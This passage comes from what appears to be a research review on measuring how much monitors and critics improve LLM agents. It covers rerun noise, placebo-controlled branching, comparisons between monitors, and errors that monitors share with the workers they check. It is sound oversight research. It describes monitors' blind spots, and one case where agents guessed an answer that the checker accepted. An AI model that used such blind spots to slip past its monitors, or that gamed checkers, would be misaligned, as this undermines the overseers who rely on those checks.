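The formula explains why monitors tend to do better over weak workers, which offer more failures to recover and fewer successes to spoil. But within a single table the break-even condition adds no information, because p exceeds d/(r + d) exactly when recoveries outnumber disruptions. The condition can predict results only if r and d stay the same when p changes, and they may not. For the older worker, which fails on 70% of the tasks, the rates above predict a gain of 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.1, or 25 points, but the actual gain is 20. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (Zhang and Chang, 2026), a review of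 348 studies, restates the formula and does not assume that r and d transfer between settings.

The r in the formula counts only tasks that failed without the monitor, but some papers use "recovery rate" for a different quantity. *Wink* (2026), about a system that corrects coding agents, reports a rate of 90.93% for runs with one intervention. A language model read the 15 steps after each intervention and judged whether the agent had got back on track. The figure covers only runs in which the system intervened, so it includes agents that would have corrected themselves anyway. Agents do correct themselves in ordinary runs, and *When to Intervene?* (2026) studies how often and how quickly.

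### One critic and three workers

Vasudev and colleagues built their critic from a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained it on 7,636 steps from agent runs, labelling each step with the final result of its run, and tested it on other tasks. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning that it gives a randomly chosen step from a failing run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen step from a successful run 94% of the time.

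They used this critic to monitor three workers: Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. The tasks came from HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts; GAIA, which tests general assistants on research with tools; and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores that the critic had not seen in training. When the risk score exceeded the flag threshold of 0.6, the system either rolled back the worker's last action or issued a warning. They tested four variants, pairing each response with either raw scores or scores calibrated on validation data. Each run allowed 15 actions and at most three interventions, and they ran each condition with two or three random seeds.

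The table gives the mean success rate without the critic, then the range over the four variants with it.

| Worker | HotPotQA (100 tasks) | GAIA (30 tasks) | ALFWorld (202 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0%, then 34.7 to 38.5% | 46.7%, then 12.2 to 16.7% | 16.1%, then 15.3 to 16.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3%, then 66.7 to 70.3% | 34.4%, then 23.3 to 31.1% | 14.7%, then 13.4 to 15.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0%, then 49.7 to 54.7% | 18.9%, then 8.9 to 14.5% | 5.8%, then 6.9 to 8.6% |

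On HotPotQA, MiniMax lost about 26 points even under the mildest variant, while GLM lost nothing under uncalibrated rollback. Most of the difference probably comes from how the workers respond to an interruption. Under intervention, MiniMax ended 46.1% of its HotPotQA runs without giving an answer, up from 3.3%. How often the critic intervened seems to matter less. Calibration cut interventions by 71% on GLM and only 3% on MiniMax, but the gap in outcomes was just as wide with raw scores, when the critic intervened 2.5 times per task on GLM and 2.8 times on MiniMax. The critic was also somewhat less accurate on MiniMax (an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.97 on GLM), which may explain some of the gap.

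In one of Qwen's runs, for example, the worker was asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2* and had the answer at once. The critic flagged its first step, so the worker started a search. The critic flagged that too, and the run ended without an answer. Vasudev and colleagues report that every disruption they observed hit a run that would otherwise have succeeded within its first two steps.

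A removal effect therefore depends on the worker and the tasks as well as the monitor. MiniMax's performance fell sharply on questions but hardly changed on ALFWorld.

The paper's 95% confidence intervals on HotPotQA and GAIA coincide with the lowest and highest seeds, so they don't show how the results would vary with other questions. MiniMax's drop on HotPotQA is still clear, since its worst seed without the critic scored 61% and its best seed with the critic scored 42%. GLM's changes on HotPotQA are all smaller than 5 points, the smallest effect the researchers expected to detect reliably. On GAIA, which has only 30 tasks, that threshold is 12 points, and only MiniMax's losses exceed it.

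The one notable gain is Qwen's rise of 2.8 points on ALFWorld, from 5.8% to 8.6%, with uncalibrated warnings. The one-sided p-value is 0.014, but the gain is below the benchmark's detection limit of 4 points. It is also the best of four variants, and if 0.014 is uncorrected, multiplying it by four to correct for this gives 0.056. Vasudev and colleagues sensibly treat the gain as evidence of direction rather than size.

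They recommend estimating p, r and d on a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before deploying a critic. Their ALFWorld pilot with Qwen gave p ≈ 0.89, r ≈ 0.12 and d ≈ 0.56, so the break-even rate was about 0.82 and the formula predicted a gain. The full experiment on 202 tasks also showed a gain from rollback, but of at most 2.1 points, while the pilot had implied 4.7. Because the worker succeeded so rarely, the pilot gave little information about d. The pilot's rates would fit 16 successes in 150 unmonitored runs, with nine of them disrupted.

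The paper's pooled counts of recoveries and disruptions are less useful. For GLM, they are 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions in 323 cases from HotPotQA and GAIA, which would mean a gain of 14 points. But none of the four variants improved GLM on either benchmark, so the counts cannot come from the same pairs as the success rates.

### Detecting trouble and responding to it

Vasudev and colleagues varied parts of the critic to find out what caused the harm. A critic with 14 billion parameters and the same training settings predicted failure slightly worse than the small critic, with an AUROC of 0.905, and the best of four larger versions reached 0.927. The researchers attribute this to the limited variety of the training data. They let only the small critic intervene, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger one would have done less damage. Changing the flag threshold didn't remove the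 harm either. For Qwen on HotPotQA, the best threshold between 0.4 and 0.9 gave 54%, compared with 57% without a critic.

Changing or removing the message had mixed effects. Intervening without the message raised Qwen's result by 2.3 points in the warning condition and lowered GLM's by the same amount, but both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Replacing the standard warning with an explanation written by the worker's own model raised Qwen's result from 49.7% to 54.0% but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%. More informative feedback can evidently do more harm when the worker handles interruptions badly.

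The most informative control replaced the critic with random interventions at the same rate. Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA was 57% without interventions, 49% with random ones, and 51% with the critic at its usual threshold. Intervening at all seems to have lowered success by about 8 points, and the critic's choice of moments recovered about 2 of them. An experiment that only switches the critic on and off would show the net loss of 6 points but could not separate these two effects.

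Zhang and Chang make this argument in general form. A monitor combines a rule for when to flag (the detector) with a response to the flag, and running without the monitor removes both. Measuring the detector's value requires keeping the response and comparing the detector with another flagging rule, such as flagging always or at random.

Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) ran such controls in *Outcome Monitors*. Their monitor is a program that checks each tool result against rules learned from clean runs, for example that a price must be positive. When a result breaks a rule, the monitor leaves it in place and adds a note naming the problem and other tools the worker could try. On 80 workflows with hidden faults, the monitor raised completion across four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. This fits the accounting, since nearly nine in ten runs failed without the monitor. In separate tests, workers completed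 43 of 114 runs when the note listed alternative tools and 30 when it did not. Moving the notes to other points in the run, while keeping their number the same, made no detectable difference (0.88 points, with a 95% interval from −4.39 to 6.14). Most of the gain apparently came from the list of tools, so an operator who credited all of it to the detector might spend money improving the wrong part.

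### How chance fills the table

A more basic problem with a paired table is that the worker makes new random choices in each run. Suppose every refund task is an independent draw with a 60% chance of success, and the monitor does nothing. Of the 40 tasks that fail the first time, 60% succeed the second time, which makes 24 apparent recoveries. Of the 60 that succeed the first time, 40% fail the second time, which makes 24 apparent disruptions. The table gives r = 0.6 and d = 0.4, as if a powerful monitor had caused all of these recoveries and disruptions.

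This problem does not bias the net change. Let a be a task's chance of success without the monitor and b its chance with it. The expected number of recoveries is the sum over tasks of (1 − a)·b, and the expected number of disruptions is the sum of a·(1 − b). Subtracting disruptions from recoveries gives the sum of b − a, which is the true removal effect. The problem can still bias the separate counts, as well as r, d and the break-even rate calculated from them. For an idle monitor, b equals a, and the expected value of each count is the sum of a·(1 − a), which is zero only if every task's result is certain.

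Current agents' results vary widely between runs of the same task. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of operations-research problems, includes three runs of one unchanged agent on each of 107 tasks. The agent solved 47 tasks at least once and 14 every time, so the runs disagreed on 33. The probability that three runs of a task disagree is 3a(1 − a), which is three times the probability of a false recovery. Dividing 33 by three therefore gives an estimate of about 11 false recoveries on this benchmark, and as many false disruptions, from a monitor that does nothing. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), three runs of one agent on the same office task, each from an identical reset state, scored between 0.000 and 0.679. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes about 54% of the variance in agents' scores to differences between repeated runs, even after excluding runs that made no genuine attempt.

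Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) studied this noise most thoroughly in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran several coding agents ten times each on 500 software problems, for 60,000 trajectories in total. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Setting the temperature to 0, which should make the model always pick its most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), did not help. Two such runs of the same model produced 93 identical tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run patched the wrong place and failed, while the second solved the problem.

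One of their agents, DeepSWE-preview, solved 52.9% of the problems in at least one of five attempts but only 15.5% in all five. By the same kind of calculation as above, comparing this agent's runs with and without an idle monitor would show roughly 7 to 10 apparent recoveries per 100 tasks and as many apparent disruptions.

These numbers change how the experiment by Vasudev and colleagues should be read. For Qwen on HotPotQA with one seed, they count 11 disruptions and 7 recoveries, which is about what an idle monitor might produce. Their estimate of what perfect failure prediction could achieve has the same weakness. They intervene only on tasks that failed without the critic, so the gain equals the number of recoveries, which is 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. For comparison, they run tasks twice and always keep the better result, which gains 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points.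 If both of those runs were unmonitored, as seems likely, these larger gains are exactly the recoveries an idle monitor would show. The critic therefore produced fewer recoveries than plain repetition for all three workers. In an exploratory analysis in the same paper, choosing between two runs gains only 5 to 6 points for Qwen and GLM, so the number of recoveries to expect from an idle monitor is uncertain, but it is clearly large enough to account for most of those seen with the critic.

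Noise can also make a harmless monitor look harmful. Return to the table with 16 recoveries and 6 disruptions, and suppose that the 100 tasks consist of the following:

- 48 always succeed and 18 always fail, whether or not the monitor is there.
- 24 are coin flips that the monitor doesn't affect. On average they produce 6 recoveries and 6 disruptions.
- 10 always fail without the monitor and always succeed with it.

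The totals are again 60 and 70, with 16 recoveries and 6 disruptions, but the monitor never lowers any task's chance of success. An operator who attributed all of these recoveries and disruptions to the monitor would think it spoils one good run in ten, and would remove it once a better worker failed on fewer than 20% of the tasks. The net change of 10 points is correct in either case.

Rerun noise makes the net change less precise, though it doesn't bias it. If an idle monitor would produce 10 recoveries and 10 disruptions in 100 tasks, the standard error of the net change in one pair of runs is about 4.5 points. McNemar's test, which Panthi and Abdelfattah use, gives the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one if recoveries and disruptions were equally likely. For 16 against 6, that probability is about 5%. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that on their 500 problems,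 with typical noise, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference requires 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point difference requires 36. Many studies don't quantify this uncertainty. Zhang and Chang looked closely at 33 comparisons that measured completed tasks, and only 14 reported an interval or a test for the difference itself.

Running each task many times in both conditions also makes it possible to estimate a and b for every task and report which tasks became more or less likely to succeed. A check that takes fewer runs is to repeat the unmonitored condition and count the recoveries that appear when nothing has changed. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, start both runs from the same intermediate state and check that their histories match, which keeps chance differences in the earlier steps out of the comparison. They also have the model always pick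 its most likely next word. Placebo continuations like those of Canale and Soulis can show how often results still vary after such a restart. Even a perfect estimate of a and b would not show whether the monitor saved one particular run.

### When cost is also an outcome

A monitor can be worth having even if it never changes a success into a failure or the reverse. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, tested SupervisorAgent, which aims to make a team of agents cheaper to run. Simple rules pick out steps with an error, signs of inefficiency such as a repeated action, or a tool result longer than 3,000 characters. A language model then approves the step, adds a hint, rewrites the tool result or asks another agent to verify it. On GAIA, with GPT-4.1 as the model throughout, the averages were:

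| | Without the supervisor | With the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50.91% | 50.91% |
| Tokens per task, in total | 527,760 | 371,120 |
| Tokens used by the supervisor itself | 0 | 57,050 |
| Time per task | 234 seconds | 321 seconds |

The supervisor doesn't improve the success rate. It cuts token use by 29.68%, including the tokens it uses itself, but adds 37% to the running time. The removal effect therefore consists of three numbers, and the operator needs to decide how much a token and a second are worth before combining them. An operator processing documents overnight would probably keep this supervisor, but might not if a customer were waiting.

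The 29.68% saving comes from the comparison with one attempt per task. The comparisons with up to two and three attempts gave savings of 16.62% and 26.45%. The equal success rates combine two more successes on the hardest tasks with two fewer on tasks of medium difficulty, but agents vary so much between runs that neither change means much.

Lin and colleagues also removed the supervisor's functions one at a time. When it no longer rewrote long tool results, the token saving fell to 15.96% and the extra running time almost disappeared, so rewriting seems to account for much of the saving and nearly all of the delay. Success fell to 47.88% without error correction and to 48.48% without hints. The researchers conclude that both functions are necessary for robustness, but these drops are only five and four tasks, respectively, out of about 165, too few to support that conclusion.

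### What "removed" can mean

Another test by Lin and colleagues, on 30 demanding GAIA tasks, shows that removing a monitor can easily change more than one thing. They connected SupervisorAgent to AWorld, an agent framework with its own checking agent, Guard. The success rate was 23.33% with no monitor, 30.00% with Guard and 36.67% with SupervisorAgent. SupervisorAgent's reported token saving of 36.54% is relative to Guard, and it used about 45% more tokens than the runs with no monitor.

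In this version, the worker's instructions also tell it to consult the supervisor while gathering information and reviewing its reasoning, so removing the supervisor means rewriting those instructions too.

An experimenter can separate the two changes by adding a third condition, which silently disconnects the monitor but still mentions it in the worker's instructions. Suppose the refund worker completes 70 tasks with the monitor, 63 with the monitor silently disconnected, and 60 when the instructions no longer mention it either. The monitor's actions then account for 7 of the 10 extra tasks, and the worker's belief that it is being monitored accounts for the other 3. People often work more carefully when they know they are being watched. Mentioning a monitor could also affect a language model, in either direction, because its behaviour depends on everything in its context. If the worker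 relies on the monitor to catch mistakes and checks less itself, it might complete only 57 tasks in the silent condition. The monitor's actions would then add 13 tasks, and the worker's belief would reduce the total by 3.

Which comparison to use depends on the decision. An operator who plans to retire the monitor will presumably also update the instructions, and should test with the updated ones. Silent disconnection is closer to what happens when the monitor crashes. The worker can still detect the disconnection if it expects replies, as in the AWorld version, where a missing supervisor would show up as a failed tool call. Hiding the monitor while it still acts is also difficult, because a worker can notice that its action has been undone.

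A worker's performance depends partly on the monitor it trained with, and no change of instructions can remove that dependence. Suppose a worker trained without a monitor completes 60 tasks alone and 70 with a monitor. Another copy trains under a monitor that blocks every refund made without reading the policy. It learns to read the policy, and afterwards it completes 68 tasks alone and 71 with the monitor. Switching the monitor off now loses only 3 tasks, but the monitor's full contribution, including its effect on training, is 11, the difference between 71 and the first worker's 60. If the monitor instead repairs mistakes during training without alerting the worker, the worker may never learn to avoid them. That worker might complete 50 tasks alone and 70 with the monitor. Switching the monitor off would then lose 20 tasks, which overstates its full contribution of 10. Measuring the full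 contribution requires a worker trained without the monitor, which for a large model is often too expensive.

Direct evidence on this is scarce. Experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues come fairly close, but they compare scaffolds, the programs that pass a model's commands to its tools and return the results. DeepSWE-preview is a version of Qwen3-32B trained to program in the R2E-Gym scaffold. At its recommended temperature, it solved 34.4% of the problems in R2E-Gym and 31.4% in a minimal scaffold it had not trained in. At temperature 0 it lost this advantage, solving 19.2% in R2E-Gym and 20.4% in the minimal scaffold, whereas the original Qwen3-32B did better in R2E-Gym (22.3% against 16.4%). Another coding model, Devstral-2, solved 63.5% in the minimal scaffold and only 34.9% in R2E-Gym. A worker's surroundings can evidently affect its results as much as a large change of model, but these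 figures give no consistent sign that workers do best in the surroundings they trained in.

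## Branching from a restored state to swap the monitor

Branching from a restored state avoids the chance differences that build up between whole runs before the monitor acts. Several monitors can also watch the same recording, so branching is a convenient way to swap monitors.

### The procedure

Canale and Soulis proceed as follows in their simulated back office:

1. Show the monitor a recorded run, one irreversible action at a time, until it objects. Approvals don't change the run, so up to this point the monitor sees what it would have seen live.
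2. Restore the state before that action, and stop if any observation differs from the recording.
3. Execute the monitor's replacement action and add the result to the worker's context.
4. Let the same worker, with the same settings, carry on alone until it declares the task complete or runs out of steps. Do this k times from the same point and note the share of successes.
5. Run k placebo continuations from the same state, with the worker's original action.
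6. Subtract the placebo success rate from the success rate after the monitor's action.

If t is the step, aₜ the original action, a′ the replacement, and Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the result is

effect = (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ).

This estimates the intervention advantage at the restored state. Canale and Soulis call it causal repair and use k = 5.

Without the check on observations, the continuations might start from a state that never occurred. For this reason, *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) kept only the 80 of 111 recorded coding runs that replayed exactly. The check can still miss hidden random state that affects nothing until later.

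*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) restores runs without executing the tools again. It restarts the agents and answers each model or tool call with the recorded reply, after checking that the request matches the recording. This restores what the agents have read but not what they have changed. For example, replaying the reply "refund issued" does not put a refund into the shop's database, so the method fails if later steps depend on that refund and nobody restores it separately.

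The effect of a correction can depend heavily on the chosen action. In one late-delivery task, the worker's 44-step run failed because the e-mail to the customer was missing or incomplete. Canale and Soulis showed the finished run to 13 models and asked each to correct it with a single action. Seven rewrote the e-mail at step 43 so that all five continuations succeeded. With the original e-mail, one of five succeeded, so the effect was +80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund amount at step 42. None of its continuations succeeded, compared with three of five placebo continuations, so its effect was −60 points.

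Five continuations on each side give little information about a single run. Even three successes against none could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.17 in Fisher's exact test). Averages over many runs are steadier. When Canale and Soulis re-scored the diagnosing models with one continuation per side, each model's average over 62 runs changed by only about 3 points. Extra money is therefore better spent on more runs than on more continuations. Canale and Soulis estimate that detecting a 10-point difference between two of the better diagnosing models takes about 84 runs, and a 5-point difference about 337.

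### What the placebo removes

The worker might have recovered from the branch point without help, and the restart itself might change the worker's behavior. Both possibilities affect the placebo continuations just as much, so subtracting the placebo results cancels them out. Fresh sampling also affects both sets of continuations equally on average, but it still adds noise.

To see how large these effects are, Canale and Soulis picked a random step in each of 62 failed runs and replayed the worker's own action there. This changed nothing about the run, and they had chosen failures that were hard to escape, yet 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without a placebo, an experimenter would have credited a useless monitor with repairing more than a quarter of the failures. After subtracting the placebo, the effect was −0.6 points. It had to be near zero because both sides do the same thing, so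 this result mainly confirms that sampling noise averages out over 62 runs.

The amount of misassigned credit depends on where the branch starts. When Canale and Soulis replayed the same 62 runs from their first irreversible action, only 3.5% succeeded. The random steps probably often fell earlier, when the worker could still read a document it had skipped the first time. The 13 diagnosing models chose steps where the placebo removed between 2 and 12 points. That is enough to reorder them. By raw success, DeepSeek V4 Pro would come fourth and Claude Opus 5.5 twelfth, but after the subtraction they are ninth and seventh. (None of the differences between the 13 models is statistically significant after correction, so neither order means much.)

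Luan and colleagues studied the same problem using whole reruns. They ran three popular multi-agent frameworks on 200 web tasks, collected 536 failures, and tried three ways to repair them, with up to three attempts each. Restarting repaired 37 failures (6.90%), asking the system to reflect on its failed answer repaired 23, and guidance from a separate critic repaired 20. The differences between the methods are not significant, but someone testing only the critic could have reported 20 repairs without learning that a plain restart does at least as well.

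A run may succeed after a restart without correcting the original error. In one task, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. They never obtained the weather records, in the original run or in any of the repairs. With reflection or a critic, they replied that they could not determine the rate. After a plain restart, they guessed 30% from general weather patterns, and the checker accepted it.

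Successful runs can also fail when rerun. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed even though they had set the temperature to 0. A study that starts with only failed runs can show this instability turning failures into successes, but not the reverse.

The next experiment compared single interventions at different points of the recorded runs. Intervening where rules and a judging model had found a symptom, with instructions tailored to it, repaired 20.15% of the failures. Intervening at a random point without this evidence repaired 3.73%, and at the last point 1.31%. These controls show that the replay mechanism alone doesn't explain the gain. But they branch from different steps than the targeted intervention, so they don't show how often the worker would have recovered from the targeted step by itself. A placebo at that step would measure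 this.

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) rolled flagged runs back to the last step where the agent gathered facts and reran them from there. This recovered 45% of failures, while a resampling control recovered 16%, so about a third of the apparent repairs would have happened without the repair method.

Replay without a placebo can also mislabel the step that caused a failure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, used replay to label more than 2,000 runs for training a diagnosing model. For each failed run, a model given the correct solution proposes a corrected action for every step in turn, from the first, and the procedure labels the earliest step whose correction leads to success as the cause. If each rerun had a 20% chance of succeeding whatever the correction, luck alone would put the label on one of the first three steps in almost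 half the runs (1 − 0.8³ = 0.49). I don't know how large that chance was in their systems, but some of the labels are presumably too early.

The placebo doesn't separate the monitor's detector from its response. One could test the two separately by branching where monitor A objected and executing an action written by monitor B.

### Five monitors on the same 87 runs

Canale and Soulis's back office is deterministic, meaning that an action in a given state always has the same result, so all the randomness comes from the models. Workers have to compensate customers for late deliveries, apply product recalls to the right orders and book damaged stock. The tasks contain traps, such as a second customer with the same name, or a memo with an innocuous title that changes the promised delivery dates. To test the checking program, the researchers ran 720 tasks with a solver that knew the answers,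 which passed them all, and with a policy that did nothing, which passed none.

The researchers chose the runs in two stages. Of 792 first attempts, mostly by four small models, 124 ended in a clean failure, meaning one without a technical error or reaching the step limit. The same worker tried each failed task twice more, and 78 failures counted as systematic because the worker failed at least two of its three attempts. The researchers then added 65 successful runs and replayed each of the 143 runs five times from its first irreversible action, without changing anything. They kept a failure if at most one of the five replays succeeded, and a success if at least four did. This left 62 failures and 41 successes, and 25 of the successes served as controls.

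The monitor had no information about how a run would end or which model had produced it. It could replace only one action per run, and Canale and Soulis deleted explanations from the replacement so that the monitor couldn't pass advice to the worker. This isolates the value of the action itself, but it probably undervalues monitors like the one in Claude Code, whose refusals come with a reason.

Each intervention subtracts 5 points from the monitor's score, whether it helps or not, and a monitor that never intervenes in a run scores 0 for that run. The net score is the average over all 87 runs.

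| Monitor | Net score (95% interval) | Effect on the 62 failing runs | Failing runs with an intervention | Effect on the 25 succeeding runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +29.1 (21 to 38) | +45.5 | 59 | +0.8 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +27.5 (19 to 36) | +43.5 | 62 | +0.8 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +21.7 (14 to 30) | +35.5 | 61 | 0.0 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +19.7 (12 to 28) | +32.9 | 62 | +0.8 | 8 |
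| GPT-6.1 Sol | +18.1 (11 to 26) | +30.6 | 62 | 0.0 | 3 |

For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash raised success by 45.5 points on the failing runs and 0.8 on the succeeding ones, an average of about 32.6 over all 87. Subtracting 5 points for each of the 61 runs in which it intervened lowers the average by 3.5 points, to 29.1.

Three of the ten differences between pairs of monitors remain significant after Holm's correction, which demands stronger evidence when researchers test many pairs at once. Gemini 3.8 Flash is significantly better than two of the three lower-scoring monitors, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is significantly better than one. The differences between these two leaders and among the other three monitors are not significant. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash shares the lead even though it is a small model, and anyone can download its weights. But the two leaders also wrote the most per decision, about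 5,900 and 8,700 tokens on average, while the others wrote between 1,000 and 1,800. Swapping the monitor therefore also changed how much reasoning went into each decision, which may explain part of the gap.

False alarms, meaning interventions in runs that were going to succeed, did almost no harm. In most of them, the monitor's refund or e-mail replaced the worker's, and the worker still completed the task. By contrast, the critic of Vasudev and colleagues caused some workers to abandon the task when it interrupted them. The researchers chose the 5-point penalty rather than measuring it, but the five monitors rank in the same order with penalties of 0, 5, 10 and 20 points.

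The net scores can't predict what a monitor would add in ordinary use, because 71% of the 87 runs were heading for failure. If only 10% were, and the other figures in the table held, the net score would be about 4.4 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and about 2 for both GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. The real value might be even lower, because only half of the clean failures survived the selection, and a monitor can add less when the worker often recovers on its own. Estimating the removal effect from branches would require sampling runs as they occur in use, including the unstable ones.

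A monitor could also score well just by recognizing the worker, because all the failures came from three of the workers, while 18 of the 25 controls came from the fourth, Qwen 3.8 Flash. A monitor that distrusted the style of the three weaker workers would catch failures without understanding them, but it would also raise many false alarms on those workers' successes. To test for this, Canale and Soulis added six more of those successes and showed them to four of the monitors. The monitors raised false alarms in 5 of 59 cases where a weaker worker had succeeded (8%) and in 16 of 90 where Qwen had (18%), the opposite of what style recognition would produce. A cleaner design would use equal numbers of failures and successes from every worker.

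The experiment covers a narrow range of conditions despite its 6,258 continuations. It uses one simulated environment, and damage reports produced almost no systematic failures, so the results rest on late deliveries and recalls. All the workers are small models, and one, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of the 62 failures. Better workers fail less often, so a study using them would need many more attempts to collect enough failures. In 210 first attempts at late-delivery tasks, Qwen 3.8 Flash produced three systematic failures, and none survived calibration.

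Because the monitor can intervene only once per run and the worker then continues alone, the experiment measures the value of one correction, not of continued monitoring. A monitor that could act repeatedly might repair runs with several separate mistakes, but it could also do more damage. Telling the monitor about the one-intervention limit might also change when it acts.

### Diagnosing afterwards and preventing live

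Canale and Soulis also had four of the five monitors diagnose the same 62 failed runs afterwards. For this task, each model is given the whole run, is told that it failed, and may replace any one action. The scoring is the same, and the live figures here leave out the interruption penalty.

| Model | Diagnosing afterwards | Preventing live | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | −14.5 (−23 to −5) |
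| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | −4.2 (−14 to +6) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | −1.6 (−10 to +7) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | +3.2 (−8 to +14) |

Only the gap for GPT-6.1 Sol is significant (p = 0.002, or 0.010 after correcting for four comparisons). An operator who picked a monitor by its ability to explain past failures might well have chosen this model, which was the weakest of the five at preventing failures.

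To explain the gap, Canale and Soulis point to what GPT-6.1 Sol did when it intervened live, rather than to the rule that the live monitor can act only before irreversible actions. In 90% of its valid diagnoses, GPT-6.1 Sol named a step where it could also have acted live, and its corrections at those steps had an effect of +48.2. In 81% of its live interventions on failing runs, it made the worker read something, such as a document or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other monitors. It also acted early, and in 40% of the runs it stepped in before the point it later named in its diagnosis. After an early prompt to read, the worker still has to make the later decision itself and can repeat its mistake.

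This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Across all 13 models' diagnoses, corrections that made the worker read something were nearly as effective as those that redid the faulty operation (+41.1 against +46.5), and corrections in the first quarter of a run were more effective than those in the middle. These comparisons involve different runs, so they don't refute the explanation, but they suggest that neither reading nor acting early is a mistake in itself. The harder part may be recognizing which of some 17 decisions to use the only intervention on. Canale and Soulis propose a more direct test, limiting the diagnosis to the same steps, but have not yet run it.

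### Guessing the last step

Checking only whether a monitor objects at the step an annotator has labelled as decisive can be misleading, though it takes less compute than running the continuations. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) show this in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, which studies simulated customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. On three sets of failed runs, a rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, agreed with the label in 67%, 88% and 96% of cases.

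The rule does so well because of how these failures are labeled. In most of them, the agent takes no harmful action but gives up and hands the customer to a human while the task is still possible. No step in such a run makes success impossible, so by convention the label goes to the point where the agent gave up, usually at the end.

Naagarajan and Streif look for decisive steps using a form of replay that needs no model. After each step of a failed run, they apply the correct database changes to the state the agent left and test whether the target state can still be reached. The decisive step is the one that makes the target unreachable, such as a wrong refund. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained such a step. On 38 failures that did, the best rule based on position alone was right 44.2% of the time, against 42.5% for a random guess. Random guessing does this well only when runs are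 very short, and the 95% interval for the positional rule is 29% to 61%. The test therefore shows that the easy advantage from position disappears, but it could not rank real diagnostic methods.

The same kind of test found a decisive step in 7.6% of a coding agent's failures and 87.4% of failures by agents handling telecom support. A monitor that only blocks harmful actions would have far more chances to prevent failures in telecom support than in coding.

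Canale and Soulis's monitors can also catch omissions, by putting whatever is missing in place of the declaration that the job is finished. Omissions were among the easiest failures to repair. When a refund was missing and the e-mail was missing or incomplete, the diagnosing models' corrections raised success by 73.5 points on average, compared with 13.4 when the run contained three or more kinds of error.

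Always guessing the last step is a poor strategy when the score depends on what happens next. When GPT-6.1 Sol had to correct the final step of every run, its effect was +28.1, compared with +45.2 when it could choose the step. When models chose the final step themselves, however, they succeeded 90% of the time, mostly because those runs lacked just one action.

Agreement between models is also a poor substitute for continuing the run. If Canale and Soulis had treated the step most often chosen by the other models as the correct answer, GPT-6 Astra would have ranked first among the 13 diagnosing models, but it ranked eighth by the effect of its corrections.

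### Monitors that share the worker's errors

A monitor that uses an outdated refund policy will approve refunds based on it. If the worker uses the same outdated policy, the monitor won't catch the mistake, though it may be excellent at catching the mistakes of a worker that errs in other ways. An experiment with one worker can't show whether a monitor is good in general or only a good match for that worker.

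Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The researchers also used some of the models to grade the others. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too.

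More recent models show the same pattern when they act as judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports on three frontier models from different providers, each of which judged 91% to 93% of the examples correctly. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Suppose two such judges serve as monitors and each is wrong on 8% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.64% of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong on about 5%, so the second judge repeats roughly six in ten of the first one's errors.

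Choosing a monitor from another company may not help much, since in that study judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. A different type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and specialized decision models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found, like Kim and colleagues, that errors become more similar as models become more capable. If an operator upgrades both the worker and the monitor to more capable models, the monitor might therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

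These studies all measure answers to questions or judgements of finished text. A monitor has a different task from the worker, and it may notice a wrong customer number that it would have mistyped itself. The figures are therefore a reason to test for shared errors, but they can't be used to estimate how many a monitor will miss.

The way to test for them is to run every monitor with every worker. Suppose there are two families of models, A and B, each with a worker and a monitor, and the removal effects in points are as follows (the figures are invented):

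| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 6 | 14 |
| Worker B | 13 | 7 |

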